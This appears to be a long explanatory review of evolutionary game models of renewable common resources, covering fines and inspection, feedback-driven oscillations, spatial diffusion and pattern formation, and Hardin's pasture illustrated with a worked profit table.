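At ρ = 0.6, the 400 units in the third round grow by 144, while the users take half, or 200. The losses shrink as the stock falls, and it levels off at 167 units, where the users harvest 83 per round. They would harvest more by taking only 30%, because the stock would then level off at 500 units and yield 150 per round. At ρ = 0.3, the stock can never grow by more than 30% in a round, so harvesting 50% each round empties it.

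### Inspection and fines

Chen and Szolnoki combined logistic growth with a choice between obeying and breaking a harvesting limit. Their cooperators add nothing to the stock but take only their legal amount, b·y/M, where b is the amount allowed when the stock is full. Defectors take 1 + k times as much. Inspectors catch a defector with a certain probability and fine it; multiplying the probability by the fine gives the expected fine, f. The share of cooperators, x, and the stock then change as follows, with N players:

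dx/dt = x(1 − x)·(f − k·b·y/M)

dy/dt = ρ·y·(1 − y/M) − N·b·(y/M)·[1 + k(1 − x)]

A defector gains k·b·y/M by exceeding the limit. This gain grows with the stock, while the expected fine stays the same, so cheating is most attractive when the resource is plentiful.

Chen and Szolnoki's examples use b = 0.5, k = 0.5 and mostly 1,000 players with a carrying capacity of 1,000. A population of cooperators therefore takes 50% of the stock per unit of time, and a population of defectors takes 75%. Regrowth is slow if ρ is below 0.5, moderate between 0.5 and 0.75, and fast above 0.75. The final states below follow from their formulas.

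| Growth rate, ρ | Expected fine, f | Cooperators | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (slow) | 0.25 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.6 (moderate) | 0.25 | 100% | 167 |
| 0.6 (moderate) | 0.025 | 84% | 100 |
| 0.6 (moderate) | 0.001 | 61% | 4 |
| 1.0 (fast) | 0.25 | 100% | 500 |
| 1.0 (fast) | 0.1 | 60% | 400 |
| 1.0 (fast) | 0.05 | 0% | 250 |

With moderate regrowth, fines determine whether a useful amount of the resource survives. Everyone cooperates if the expected fine exceeds the gain from cheating when the stock is at the level that cooperators alone would leave. At ρ = 0.6, that level is 167 units and the gain is about 0.042. If the expected fine is smaller than the gain, defectors spread and reduce the stock until the gain from cheating no longer exceeds the fine. In this range, halving the expected fine halves the final stock.

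With fast regrowth, the resource survives whatever the players do. At ρ = 1 and an expected fine of 0.05, only defectors remain, and the resource stays at 250 units. They would still be better off if they all cooperated. Each defector draws about 0.19 per unit of time and keeps 0.14 after fines, while each member of a fully cooperative population draws 0.25.

For a given fine, faster regrowth produces more resource but can reduce cooperation. An expected fine of 0.1 leads to full cooperation at ρ = 0.6, where the stock is 167, but only 60% cooperation at ρ = 1, where the stock is 400. An abundant resource favours defectors here, as it does in the refilling game, but the consequences are milder because the stock doesn't depend on cooperators to refill it.

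### How full cooperation can exhaust a resource

In the example with slow regrowth, everyone ends up obeying the limit, but the stock still disappears because the limit allows cooperators to take half of whatever is left, while the stock can replace at most 30% of itself per unit of time. The permitted amount falls with the stock, but the permitted share is too high at every stock level. A limit of 15% would instead leave 500 units and yield 75 per unit of time, the most this resource can provide.

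Exhaustion of the resource also helps to produce the cooperation. Defectors take one and a half times their share, so their extra gain approaches zero as the stock does, while the fine imposed by inspectors stays the same. Once the fine outweighs the gain, defectors switch to cooperating, and any positive fine would eventually have this effect. The proportion of cooperators is therefore a poor measure of success in this model, since it can reach 100% as a result of the resource running out.

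Tu and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that a fully cooperative population always harvests at a rate below ρ and a population of defectors always harvests above it. Whether cooperation saves a renewable resource therefore depends partly on how the modeller defines cooperation.

They also tested a rule without fines, in which players respond directly to the stock. A cooperator defects with probability y/M, and a defector cooperates with probability 1 − y/M. With ρ = 0.6 and Chen and Szolnoki's harvest rates, the equations lead to 88% cooperators and a stock of 118. Responding to scarcity can therefore replace a moderate fine, but the rule assumes that people restrain themselves when the resource is low, even though defecting still gives a higher payoff.

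Chen and Szolnoki checked their equations by simulating individuals who copy players with higher payoffs, and found the same outcomes. But their model leaves out the cost of inspection and assumes that the probability of catching a defector doesn't depend on how many defectors there are. Both simplifications make fines look more effective than they would be where inspectors are expensive or few.

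### Paying back a fixed amount or a share

In the model of Yan and colleagues, everyone draws the same endowment, b·y/M. Cooperators pay something back, and inspectors fine players who don't. If the payment is a fixed amount g, a cooperator earns b·y/M − g and a defector earns b·y/M − f on average. The endowments cancel, leaving

dx/dt = x(1 − x)·(f − g)

Cooperation spreads to everyone if the expected fine exceeds g and disappears if it is smaller. The condition of the resource does not affect this outcome, just as the fullness of the single common pool did not affect it in the refilling game. Each unit a player returns adds one unit to the stock, equivalent to a multiplication factor of 1, so the fine is the players' only reason to contribute.

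Fixed payments can keep a slowly growing resource going. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, 1,000 players draw half the stock per unit of time, the growth rate ρ is 0.1, each cooperator's contribution g is 0.1, and the fine f is 0.25. All the players end up cooperating, and the stock settles at 236 units. At that level, regrowth adds 18 units and contributions add 100, which together match the harvest of 118. If the expected fine fell below 0.1, cooperators would disappear and the stock would run out.

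When cooperators instead return a share s of their endowment, the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)·(f − s·b·y/M)

A cooperator now gives up more when the stock is fuller. With b = 0.5 and s = 0.5, a cooperator gives up 0.25 when the stock is full and 0.025 when it is one-tenth full.

If contributions reach the stock immediately, this model is mathematically the same as Chen and Szolnoki's, because returning part of a harvest has the same effect as taking less in the first place. A player who draws 0.75 from a full stock and returns a third of that harvest removes a net 0.5, the same amount a law-abiding player takes in their example. A defector removes 0.75 in both models.

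Yan and colleagues then delayed the payments. In their example with moderate regrowth and weak fines, the population and the stock settled down when the delay was 50 units of time but rose and fell indefinitely when it was 59. They calculated a critical delay of about 58.3, which is specific to the values in that example.

The swings arise because players respond to the current stock, but their contributions reach it only after a delay. When the stock is low, players give up little by contributing, so cooperators spread. By the time the stock has recovered and players must give up more to contribute, contributions from the period of high cooperation are still arriving, and the stock overshoots. Cooperators then decline, and the resulting drop in contributions also reaches the stock late.

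Averaged over time, cooperation and the stock are the same as with a shorter delay. But Yan and colleagues warn that large swings could lead to extinction in a small system subject to chance. Delay had no such effect when fines were strong enough to produce full cooperation, and it did not keep a slowly growing resource from running out.

### A resource that changes the payoffs

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016) took a more general approach in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, without specifying how much anyone harvests. Players meet in pairs, and their payoffs depend on the state of the resource, n, which ranges from 0 (depleted) to 1 (replete). Between these extremes, the payoffs are a weighted average of those at either end.

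Four numbers summarise the players' incentives:

- u_c and u_d are the gains from cooperating instead of defecting in the depleted state, when the partner is a cooperator and a defector respectively
- w_c and w_d are the corresponding gains from defecting instead of cooperating in the replete state

Weitz and colleagues assume that w_c and w_d are positive, so defecting always pays when the resource is plentiful. The two feedback equations are:

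ε·dx/dt = x(1 − x)·{(1 − n)[u_c·x + u_d(1 − x)] − n[w_c·x + w_d(1 − x)]}

dn/dt = n(1 − n)·[θx − (1 − x)]

The expression in curly brackets is the advantage of cooperating at the current state of the resource. A small ε means that strategies change quickly compared with the resource. θ is the rate at which cooperators improve the resource divided by the rate at which defectors degrade it. The resource improves whenever the share of cooperators exceeds 1/(1 + θ), which is one third if θ = 2. The resource follows a logistic curve, but the players set its growth rate, so it can't recover if everyone defects.

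Three long-run outcomes are possible:

| Outcome | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Recovery to a steady, intermediate level | u_d > 0, u_c > −θ·u_d and u_c·w_d < u_d·w_c |
| Repeated swings between plenty and depletion | u_d > 0 and u_c·w_d > u_d·w_c |
| Collapse | u_d ≤ 0, or u_c ≤ −θ·u_d |

Avoiding collapse requires that, when the resource is depleted, a cooperator among defectors does better than the defectors. Otherwise nobody starts the recovery. It is not enough for cooperators to do well with one another. Suppose u_c is positive but u_d is negative, and the population starts with many cooperators and a poor resource. The cooperators restore the resource, but defectors spread once it is plentiful and degrade it again. By then, the few remaining cooperators mostly meet defectors and do worse than them. As with a large initial stock in the refilling game, too few cooperators survive the period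 of abundance to end the later shortage.

Some cooperators can also survive when the resource collapses. If θ = 2, u_d = 1 and u_c = −3, a mixed population with 25% cooperators can persist in the depleted state, but this is less than the one third needed to improve the resource.

Whether the system recovers or swings depends on whether each strategy gains more when common or when rare. u_c·w_d combines the two strategies' advantages when each is common, and u_d·w_c combines them when each is rare. If strategies gain most when common, a takeover accelerates once under way and goes too far before the other strategy can return. If they gain most when rare, the rare strategy returns early and the swings die out.

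Weitz and colleagues give an example of each, both with θ = 2:

- With u_c = 1.5, u_d = 0.25, w_c = 0.5 and w_d = 0.25, the products are 0.375 and 0.125, and the system swings.
- With u_c = 1.5, u_d = 0.95, w_c = 3 and w_d = 1, they are 1.5 and 2.85. The population settles at one third cooperators, with the resource at about 0.40.

Cooperators spread while the resource is depleted and restore it, then defectors spread while it is plentiful and run it down again. Each cycle brings the resource closer to full replenishment and full depletion than the last, and the system spends longer near each extreme. Weitz and colleagues call this an oscillating tragedy of the commons. Their equations allow the share of cooperators to become tiny without reaching zero. In a finite population whose members can only imitate one another, cooperators would probably die out during one of the long periods of defection,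 and the cycle would end in collapse.

If the two products are exactly equal, the system cycles indefinitely on a loop whose size depends on where it started. The products are equal under Chen and Szolnoki's payoffs because the advantage of obeying the limit doesn't depend on how many others obey it. Their model still settles down, because the resource regrows proportionally faster when it is low than when it is high, whatever the players do, and this damps the swings. The delay in Yan and colleagues' model can overcome the damping.

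Random changes of strategy also alter the swings. In *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) let a small fraction of players switch at random between cooperating and defecting, and found that the swings can settle into a cycle of constant size from almost any starting point. Unless random switching is very rare, the cycle stays away from complete depletion, and above a certain rate of switching there is no cycle. They also showed that giving cooperators an external incentive can stop the cycle and hold the resource at a high level.

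Weak enforcement may not prevent swings between cooperation and defection. *Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons* models a shared resource with inspection and fines. In the model, cooperation rises after the stock has run out, but if fines are low and inspection is infrequent, defection returns once the stock recovers. Other work, including *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (2019), extends the feedback model to individual players with fixed locations.

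### Several populations sharing one resource

Fisheries and river basins often cross borders, so a population with good rules may share its resource with others that have none. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) models a resource shared by one "responsible" population, whose incentives would sustain the resource if it were alone, and any number of "greedy" ones, whose members always do better by defecting and so all end up doing it. An authority in each greedy population chooses how intensively its members extract, to maximise the extraction rate multiplied by the long-run level of the resource.

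The resource collapses if the greedy populations together extract it faster than the responsible population can restore it. Below that rate, greater extraction initially depletes the resource, which encourages more members of the responsible population to cooperate. Their restraint partly makes up for what the others take.

Vahmian and Paarporn found one equilibrium in which the resource is sustained and all greedy authorities extract at the same rate. As the number of greedy authorities grows, the resource declines towards zero unless the responsible population gains from cooperating with a cooperator when the resource is depleted. If this gain, u_c, is positive, the resource approaches u_c/(u_c + w_c). With w_c = 2.1, this is 28% of its maximum for u_c = 0.8 and 9% for u_c = 0.2.

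The positive levels are a best case. When u_c is positive and there are many greedy authorities, their combined extraction equals the restoration rate, and any further increase would destroy the resource. A range of lower levels is then also stable, but Vahmian and Paarporn assume that the highest one occurs. They also set aside equilibria in which the resource is already lost because the other authorities extract so much that no single authority can save it by holding back, and so none has a reason to. Even in the best case, each greedy population's return shrinks towards zero as more of them share what the resource can provide.

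### Rewards and punishments in repeated games

Players in the models so far don't remember their partners. In *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), pairs play many rounds together. A strategy consists of the probability p of cooperating after the partner has cooperated and the probability q of cooperating after the partner has defected. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, has p = 1 and q = 0. The whole population uses one strategy until a slightly different one that earns more replaces it.

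A cooperator gives up c to provide its partner with a larger benefit B, which is somewhat higher when the resource is plentiful. The resource improves when p + q is greater than 1. Without rewards or fines, the equations imply that both probabilities rise if p − q is greater than c/B and fall if it is smaller. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if players treat cooperators sufficiently better than defectors.

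For example, with c = 1 and a benefit of 2 in the depleted state and 2.2 in the replete state, a population that starts with p = 0.95 and q = 0.1 becomes fully cooperative and fills the resource. One that starts with p = 0.5 and q = 0.3 distinguishes too little between partners, so it stops cooperating and exhausts the resource. Strategies close to tit-for-tat can save a resource even when defecting gives the higher payoff in any single round at every resource level, which cannot happen in Weitz and colleagues' model.

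Incentives are needed to prevent complete depletion from every starting strategy. Mandal and colleagues consider a reward for cooperating with a defector and a fine for defecting against a cooperator. The reward in the depleted state must exceed c, because a cooperator facing a defector loses c and receives only the reward. This is the same as Weitz and colleagues' requirement that u_d be positive. With c = 1 and B = 2, complete depletion is impossible if the reward and the fine add up to more than 3 and the reward is greater than the fine minus 1.

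Too small a reward can also make the strategies and the resource swing. Mandal and colleagues set the fine at 1.6 in the depleted state and both incentives at 0.5 in the replete state. They found that the strategies and the resource settled when the reward was above 1.6 but cycled indefinitely when it was 1.5. Weitz and colleagues' comparison of two products gives the same boundary of 1.6 for these payoffs, so memory does not shift it in this example.

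In this model, an outside institution imposes the fines and pays the rewards, so players cannot free-ride on its upkeep. This considerably simplifies the situation of a community that must fund its own institution. Such a community would have to pay the rewards needed to prevent depletion when the resource is low, which is also when its users can least afford them.

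## What changes when the resource or the players spread through space?

In the refilling game, each pool belongs to one group and no player leaves its site, so cooperators share what they produce only with their neighbours. But fish, nutrients and groundwater move, and so do the people and organisms that use them. A moving resource carries some of the cooperators' output to places where nobody contributes, and defectors that move can seek out places where cooperators are common.

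### A resource that leaks away

A 2007 paper in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* on spatial public-goods games with common resource dynamics models a group game in which the resource is a stock that diffuses between lattice sites. Its main claim is that investors, the players who pay to produce the resource, win by raising their population density while keeping the resource level low. This seems at odds with the refilling game, where cooperators inside a cluster have full pools, but a low stock need not mean low production. If a dense population uses up the resource where it is produced, little remains to diffuse to free riders.

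Chen and Perc's pools do not leak, but the effect of leakage can be calculated from their equations. Suppose each pool passes a share s of its new contributions, in equal parts, to the pools centred on the four neighbouring sites. Once the initial stock is gone, with b = 10, c = 1 and α = 10, a cooperator's payoff advantage over an adjacent defector is 17 − 5s along a straight frontier, and 1 − 7s for one defector among cooperators or one cooperator among defectors.

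| Share that leaks, s | Lead along a straight frontier | Lead beside a lone defector or as a lone cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 1 |
| 10% | 16.5 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 16 | −0.4 |
| 40% | 15 | −1.8 |

Leakage between neighbouring pools has little effect along the frontier between cooperators and defectors, but a lone defector earns more than its neighbours once more than a seventh of the contributions leak. Contributions from the surrounding pools leak into the pools that lack the defector's contribution, and the cooperators next to the defector bear part of the loss.

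Allen, Gore and Nowak (2013), in *Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods*, studied leakage in colonies of cells that produce a useful chemical. They represented the colony's shape and the chemical's diffusion as graphs. Each cell's output can reach many others, so the cells play a group game without fixed groups, and the resource is the local amount of the chemical. Whether cooperation succeeds depends on the chemical's benefit and cost, the amount a producer retains, and the average amount each of its neighbours retains. They found that cooperation is generally favoured when the chemical diffuses and decays slowly, and when the colony has few dimensions, such as a chain of cells instead of a solid mass.

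Even where free riders must eventually win, they may take a very long time. Kimmel, Gerlee and Altrock (2019), in *Time scales and wave formation in non-linear spatial public goods games*, modelled producer and free-riding cells that consume the same diffusing growth factor, which only the producers replenish. Making it slows the producers' growth. This is again a group game without fixed groups. Kimmel and colleagues estimated how long the system takes to come close to extinction in various spatial settings. In some of them, the tragedy of the commons would not occur within any meaningful lifetime of the system, so a model's final state can be a poor guide to what an observer would see.

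### Ecological public goods

Chen and Perc keep the population size constant. In *Evolutionary games and population dynamics*, Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli (2006) use the ordinary one-round group game, in which no stock carries over, but let the population grow when returns from the public good are high and shrink when they are low. Population density thus takes the place of the resource.

Density also determines group size. Cooperators occupy a fraction u of the available space and defectors a fraction v, which leaves a fraction w = 1 − u − v free. An individual tries to form a group of up to G members, and each of the other G − 1 places stays empty with probability w. Individuals in a sparse population therefore find few partners, and an individual that finds none does not play.

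Small groups make contributing worthwhile. With r = 2.5, a cooperator gets back 1.25 units for each unit contributed in a group of two, but only 0.83 in a group of three and 0.31 in a group of eight. The table averages over all the groups that can form when G = 8 and c = 1. The last column is also the difference between a cooperator's and a defector's average payoff.

| Population density | Chance of finding no partner | Average net return on contributing |
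|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | +0.06 |
| 10% | 48% | +0.06 |
| 20% | 21% | −0.01 |
| 30% | 8% | −0.14 |
| 50% | 1% | −0.39 |

Individuals gain by contributing as long as the density is below about 19%. In a denser population, groups are larger and defectors spread, which lowers the average return. Fewer individuals are then born, and the density falls. As groups become smaller, cooperators recover and the density rises again. This cycle can keep cooperators alive without neighbourhoods, even though r is far below G.

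The feedback does not guarantee survival. In a correction to the original paper, Hauert and colleagues described how it fails as r decreases. For groups of up to eight and a death rate of 0.5, the steady mixture of cooperators and defectors becomes unstable at an r of about 2.77. Just below that value, the population oscillates indefinitely. If r falls a little further, the oscillations grow until the whole population dies out.

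### Slow cooperators and fast defectors

Wakano, Nowak and Hauert (2009), in *Spatial dynamics of ecological public goods*, gave this population a two-dimensional space in which to move. The densities u and v now vary from place to place and change as follows:

∂u/∂t = D_C∇²u + u[w(f_C + β) − δ]

∂v/∂t = D_D∇²v + v[w(f_D + β) − δ]

The first term in each equation describes random movement. ∇²u is positive where cooperators are scarcer than in the surroundings, so they flow in, and negative where they are more common. D_C and D_D are the rates at which the two types spread. In the brackets, β is a baseline birth rate and δ the death rate, the same for both types. Births also depend on the free space w and on the payoffs f_C and f_D. With c = 1, these payoffs are:

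f_D = r·u/(1 − w)·[1 − (1 − w^G)/(G(1 − w))]

f_C = f_D + (r/G)(1 − w^G)/(1 − w) − (r − 1)w^(G−1) − 1

The terms added to f_D are the average net return on contributing, as in the last column of the table.

Wakano and colleagues used G = 8, β = 1 and δ = 1.2. Since deaths exceed baseline births, defectors cannot survive without cooperators. Without movement, the population dies out from any starting point if r is below 2.366. Between 2.366 and 6.53, cooperators and defectors can coexist, but a population that starts too sparse or with too many defectors still dies out. Above 6.53, defectors disappear.

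At r = 2.5, for example, the two types balance when cooperators fill 7.8% of the space and defectors 11%. This leaves 81.2% of the space free, and both types earn about 0.48. The birth rate, 0.812 × (0.48 + 1), equals the death rate of 1.2.

When defectors spread faster than cooperators, this balanced population can go from evenly spread to concentrated in spots or stripes. Suppose a few extra cooperators appear at one point. They raise everyone's payoff there, so both types multiply. Many of the additional defectors move into the surrounding ring and exploit the cooperators there, and both types decline. With few defectors left in the ring, cooperators just beyond it do better and form a second peak. The process repeats until the spots or stripes cover the whole space.

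This is a Turing pattern, named after Alan Turing, who showed in 1952 how diffusion can turn a uniform mixture into a patterned one. It needs an activator, which promotes the growth of both components, and an inhibitor, which suppresses them and spreads faster. Here, cooperators are the activator and defectors are the inhibitor. Because cooperators move slowly, they stay together in productive patches. Defectors move faster, so they find those patches easily but also leave before they can fully exploit them.

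### Survival through patterns and chaos

More importantly, spreading through space can keep a population alive at values of r where it would otherwise die out. At r = 2.24, with defectors spreading ten times as fast as cooperators, the population survives in stationary spots and stripes. If defectors are only moderately faster, the patterns never settle. For these changing patterns, Wakano and Hauert (2011), in *Pattern formation and chaos in spatial ecological public goods games*, measured how quickly a small difference between two otherwise identical populations grows. A positive rate is a sign of chaos.

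| r | Speed of defectors relative to cooperators | Without space | With space | Growth rate of small differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.34 | 2 | extinction | chaos | +0.165 |
| 2.34 | 4 | extinction | calm periods and sudden bursts | +0.238 |
| 2.34 | 100 | extinction | stationary pattern | −0.003 |
| 2.5 | 2 | possible coexistence | uniform coexistence | −0.043 |
| 2.5 | 100 | possible coexistence | stationary pattern | −0.002 |

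At the rate in the first row, a difference grows tenfold in about 14 units of time. Simulations that started from a perfectly symmetrical arrangement should have stayed symmetrical, but tiny computer rounding errors grew until the symmetry disappeared.

Wakano and Hauert traced the chaos to two competing instabilities. The first is the growing oscillation that destroys the population in the model without space. The second is the tendency to form Turing patterns, which strengthens as defectors move faster. If only the oscillation is present, the population dies out in space too. If the pattern-forming tendency is much stronger, the pattern suppresses the oscillation and the population settles into spots or stripes. Chaos occurs when the two are of similar strength.

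In the chaotic case, cooperators and defectors repeatedly die out in one place and then recolonize it from elsewhere. A small group of cooperators entering empty space can multiply rapidly before defectors catch up. By the time the new colony collapses, migrants from it may have started others nearby. The population survives because the collapses do not happen everywhere at once. However, Wakano and Hauert could not rule out that the chaos ends in extinction after a very long time.

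Whether patterns form depends on productivity, r, and on how fast each type spreads. When r is about 2.37, Turing patterns appear only if defectors spread more than 4.7 times as fast as cooperators. Above an r of about 3.3, no patterns form at any speed. If cooperators spread faster, space makes almost no difference, apart from a small chaotic region close to the extinction threshold.

These results depend on a variable population size. When Wakano and colleagues held the density constant, cooperators died out both with and without space. Space alone can protect cooperators on a lattice with one player per site, because a cooperator inside a cluster has only cooperators as neighbors. In continuous space, diffusion carries some defectors everywhere, so cooperators can never keep an area free of them and benefit from space only when local densities can differ.

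The model by Wakano and colleagues has limited implications for the refilling game. Chen and Perc warned that movement might undermine cooperation by breaking up clusters, whereas in this model fast-moving defectors help cooperators survive. But individuals in the model inherit both a strategy and a speed. Wakano and colleagues justify the difference in speed by noting that defectors deplete their surroundings and have to move on. Tying speed to strategy is less natural when players copy one another, since a player who adopts a new strategy need not start moving faster or slower.

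### Local waves and clusters

Population density is one way to represent the condition of a shared resource. *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons*, by Lin and Weitz, instead gives each site of a 100 × 100 lattice its own resource level between 0 and 1. Players meet in pairs, and the resource level determines their payoffs, as in the feedback equations of Weitz and colleagues. Players do not draw income from the resource as they would from a stock.

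In each event, a randomly chosen player plays against a random neighbour, with payoffs that depend on the average resource level at their two sites. The first player then reproduces with a probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen neighbour. Lin and Weitz chose the neighbour to be replaced separately from the opponent because this rule reproduces the original feedback equations in a large well-mixed population, whereas always replacing the opponent does not.

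In Lin and Weitz's model, after each player has had one turn on average, cooperators raise the resource at their own sites and defectors lower it. The resource then diffuses to neighbouring sites. Lin and Weitz compared a resource that stays in place, one that spreads at a moderate rate (a diffusivity of 1), and one that evens out instantly across the lattice. They ran 20 simulations for each of 1,681 combinations of payoffs. They counted a run as a tragedy if the resource averaged below 1% of its maximum in the last fifth of the run, or if cooperation or the resource swung across more than 98% of its range.

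Space changed which payoffs led to a tragedy of the commons. Weitz and colleagues' equations predict collapse when a lone cooperator does worse than defectors in the depleted state. On the lattice, cooperators who do well with one another can sometimes avert that collapse, because clustering gives them cooperating partners even when they are rare overall.

Cooperators gain more from being scattered than clustered when they do well against defectors but badly with one another. Lin and Weitz found that, in this case, local interaction reduced the range of payoffs at which the resource survived.

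One set of payoffs illustrates how the patterns depend on diffusion. In the depleted state, a cooperator earns 1.5 more than a defector when its partner cooperates, but 0.5 less when its partner defects. The three diffusion settings produced different histories:

- With no diffusion, cooperators spread outwards in a circular wave. The wave left rich patches behind it, which defectors then invaded.
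- With moderate diffusion, small groups of cooperators moved around and divided, with defectors following them. The resource stayed concentrated near the cooperators.
- With instant diffusion, the cooperators formed one large cluster that grew and shrank by increasing amounts until they died out.

On the lattice, the whole population kept swinging between plenty and depletion only when the resource diffused instantly. Instant diffusion evens out the resource, so all players face the same level at the same time and switch strategies together. When the resource is local, some places can recover while others decline.

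This example is hard to apply to a fishery or a pasture because two defectors earn 6 each when the resource is depleted and only 1 each when it is plentiful. The resource affects which strategy spreads, but a plentiful resource does not make these players richer. The results are better evidence about when and where behaviour changes than about how much food or income a community can sustain.

### The speed of local feedback

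Chen, Guan and Wu also used a pairwise game with a resource level at every site, but their resource does not diffuse. A player's payoffs depend half on its own site and one eighth on each of the four neighbouring sites, and its strategy affects those sites in the same proportions. The population cycles between depletion and recovery when the resource responds slowly, and settles into clusters when it responds faster.

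When cooperators restore the resource twice as fast as defectors deplete it, a region of cooperators at the slow setting of 0.005 needs 100 Monte Carlo steps to restore a fully depleted site. A region of defectors needs 200 steps to exhaust a full one. At 0.016, where the cycles eventually stop, these times fall to about 31 and 63 steps.

The transition begins with spiral waves, which join up and break into clusters that keep moving. Cooperators advance into depleted areas, where contributing gives the higher payoff, and restore them. Defectors move into the recovered areas and deplete them. Because different parts of the lattice go through these stages at different times, the total number of cooperators and the average resource level barely change once they have settled.

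Faster feedback makes the clusters smaller and shortens the time to reach a steady state. It does not raise the average share of cooperators, which is 1/(1 + θ) whether or not the population cycles. This is the same balance point as in Weitz and colleagues' equations. The feedback speed needed to stop the cycles is highest at θ = 1, when cooperators improve the resource at the same rate as defectors damage it.

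Chen, Guan and Wu compared the simulations with equations for a population in which resource levels differ between sites but players meet random partners. For most values of θ, these equations also predict that the cycles end when feedback is fast enough, but the critical speed is higher than on the lattice. Local differences in the resource therefore help stabilise the system even without lasting neighbourhoods, and clustering stabilises it further. The lattice also has to be large enough for separate regions to develop.

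The benefit of fast feedback may depend on its being local. In *Three-state coevolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedback* (2025), the same three researchers studied a lattice on which some sites are empty and the whole population shares one environment. This is a pairwise game too, but the environment affects survival instead of payoffs. When the simulation selects an individual, it dies with probability

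1 / (1 + n·exp(10P))

where n is the state of the environment, from 0 to 1, and P is the individual's average payoff from its four neighbouring sites. Cooperating gives the partner a benefit of 1 and costs 0.3. In a poor environment with n = 0.1, a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours has a payoff of 0.7 and dies with a probability of about 0.9%. A defector surrounded by defectors earns nothing and dies with a probability of 91%. Offspring fill empty sites and occasionally adopt the opposite strategy from their parent.

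In this model, a slowly changing environment helps stabilise the population. Cooperators form tight clusters, the population grows, and the environment improves until defectors begin to invade. If the environment changes slowly, it can still support the remaining clusters when cooperators are at their fewest. Cooperators then recover, and the swings shrink until the population settles. If the environment changes quickly, it deteriorates before the clusters can recover. The population then stays small in a poor environment, with occasional bursts of growth.

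Those bursts are most regular when strategies change randomly at an intermediate rate. For the two fastest environments that Chen, Wu and Guan tested, the average population and environmental quality were highest when between 1% and 10% of offspring switched strategy. Raising the cost of cooperation from 0.3 to 0.4 eliminated the steady state at every setting they examined, so a helpful environmental response cannot compensate for too strong an incentive to defect.

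Faster feedback has opposite effects in the two models. One possible explanation is that the environment is local in one and shared in the other. Fast feedback lets each area correct itself independently when the environment is local, but it exposes every cluster to the same decline at once when the environment is shared. The models also differ in their strategy rules and in whether the population can shrink, so comparing them can't establish that this is the cause.

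Feedback is even more local in the pairwise game of Betz and colleagues, where the resource is a payoff state attached to each link between two players. They found a stable mixture of strategies on sparse networks, which is consistent with local feedback preventing the whole population from switching strategies at the same time.

### Moving towards better environments

Individuals in Wakano and colleagues' model move at random, but fishing crews, herders and many animals head for places where the resource looks better. In *Spatial Pattern Formation in Eco-Evolutionary Games with Environment-Driven Motion*, Yao and Cooney (2025) modelled this behaviour with low-effort harvesters, who take less and correspond to cooperators, and high-effort harvesters, who correspond to defectors.

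The harvesters play a pairwise game whose payoffs depend on local environmental quality, an index between 0 and 1. The resource is therefore a payoff state, although Yao and Cooney base its dynamics on a renewable stock under harvest. Environmental quality diffuses through space. Higher payoffs increase the number of harvesters, and crowding reduces it. Both types of harvester tend to move towards better environments, but one type may respond more strongly than the other to differences in quality.

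Yao and Cooney tested whether small local differences would grow or fade in an otherwise uniform population, then followed the patterns in simulations. Patterns can form when low-effort harvesters move toward better environments more strongly than high-effort ones do. The low-effort harvesters' restraint improves those environments further, which attracts more of them. The resulting clusters have better environments, more low-effort harvesters and higher average payoffs than their surroundings.

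For some parameter values, however, the total number of harvesters, their average payoff and the average quality of the environment were all lower than in the same model without movement. Yao and Cooney call this a spatial social dilemma. Each harvester moves towards a better place, but together these movements make the environment worse overall.

*Evolution of cooperation in spatio-temporal evolutionary games with public goods feedback* adds diffusion to a model in which a public good and the players' strategies affect each other. According to Yao and Cooney's summary of this line of work, random movement and a diffusing resource can also create areas with more cooperators and more of the public good.

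A prosperous cluster is weak evidence that movement has helped the population as a whole. In Wakano and colleagues' simulations, spatial patterns raised both the average density of the whole population and the proportion of cooperators. In Yao and Cooney's model, similarly prosperous clusters can accompany a decline in the total population.

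## How do these models relate to the tragedy of the commons?

The tragedy of the commons originally referred to people taking too much from a shared resource, but the phrase usually has a broader meaning in work on public-goods games. Defectors in the refilling game, by contrast with the people in the original tragedy, take no more than anyone else.

### Hardin's pasture

Garrett Hardin's *Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) describes a pasture open to all, where each herder decides how many cattle to keep. A herder who adds an animal receives all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly +1. All the herders share the harm from the extra grazing, so the owner bears only a fraction of −1. Each herder therefore keeps adding animals until together they ruin the pasture. Hardin wrote that the arrangement might work for centuries, as long as wars, poaching and disease kept the numbers of people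 and cattle low.

Hardin used the pasture as an illustration in an essay about human population growth, and credited the idea to an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. Lloyd asked, "Why are the cattle on a common so puny and stunted?" (reprinted in The Land). His answer, quoted by Balestra, Bréchet and Lambrecht (2012) in *Property rights with biological spillovers*, was that an animal a farmer adds to his own field eats grass that his other cattle would have eaten, but on a common it eats into the food of everyone's cattle. Balestra and colleagues point out that Hardin added the claim that ruin is inevitable, and that the economist Gordon had already analysed overfishing more rigorously.

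Suppose eight herders share a pasture and each animal earns a profit of 18 − T/4, where T is the total number of cattle. The formula comes from a laboratory game that Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002) analyse in *Appropriating the Commons*.

| Cattle per herder | Profit per animal | Profit per herder | Gain to one herder from adding an animal | Combined loss to the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
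| 4 | 10 | 40 | 8.75 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 40 | 6.5 | 8.75 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 4.25 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 4 | 28 | 2 | 12.25 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | −0.25 | 14 |

When each herder has five cattle, a sixth animal earns its owner 7.75 but lowers the profit on the owner's other five by 1.25 in total. The owner gains 6.5, while the other seven herders lose 8.75 between them. Herders keep gaining from adding cattle until they have eight each, at which point each earns 16 instead of the 40 they each earned with five. A single owner of the whole pasture would keep 36 animals, the most profitable number.

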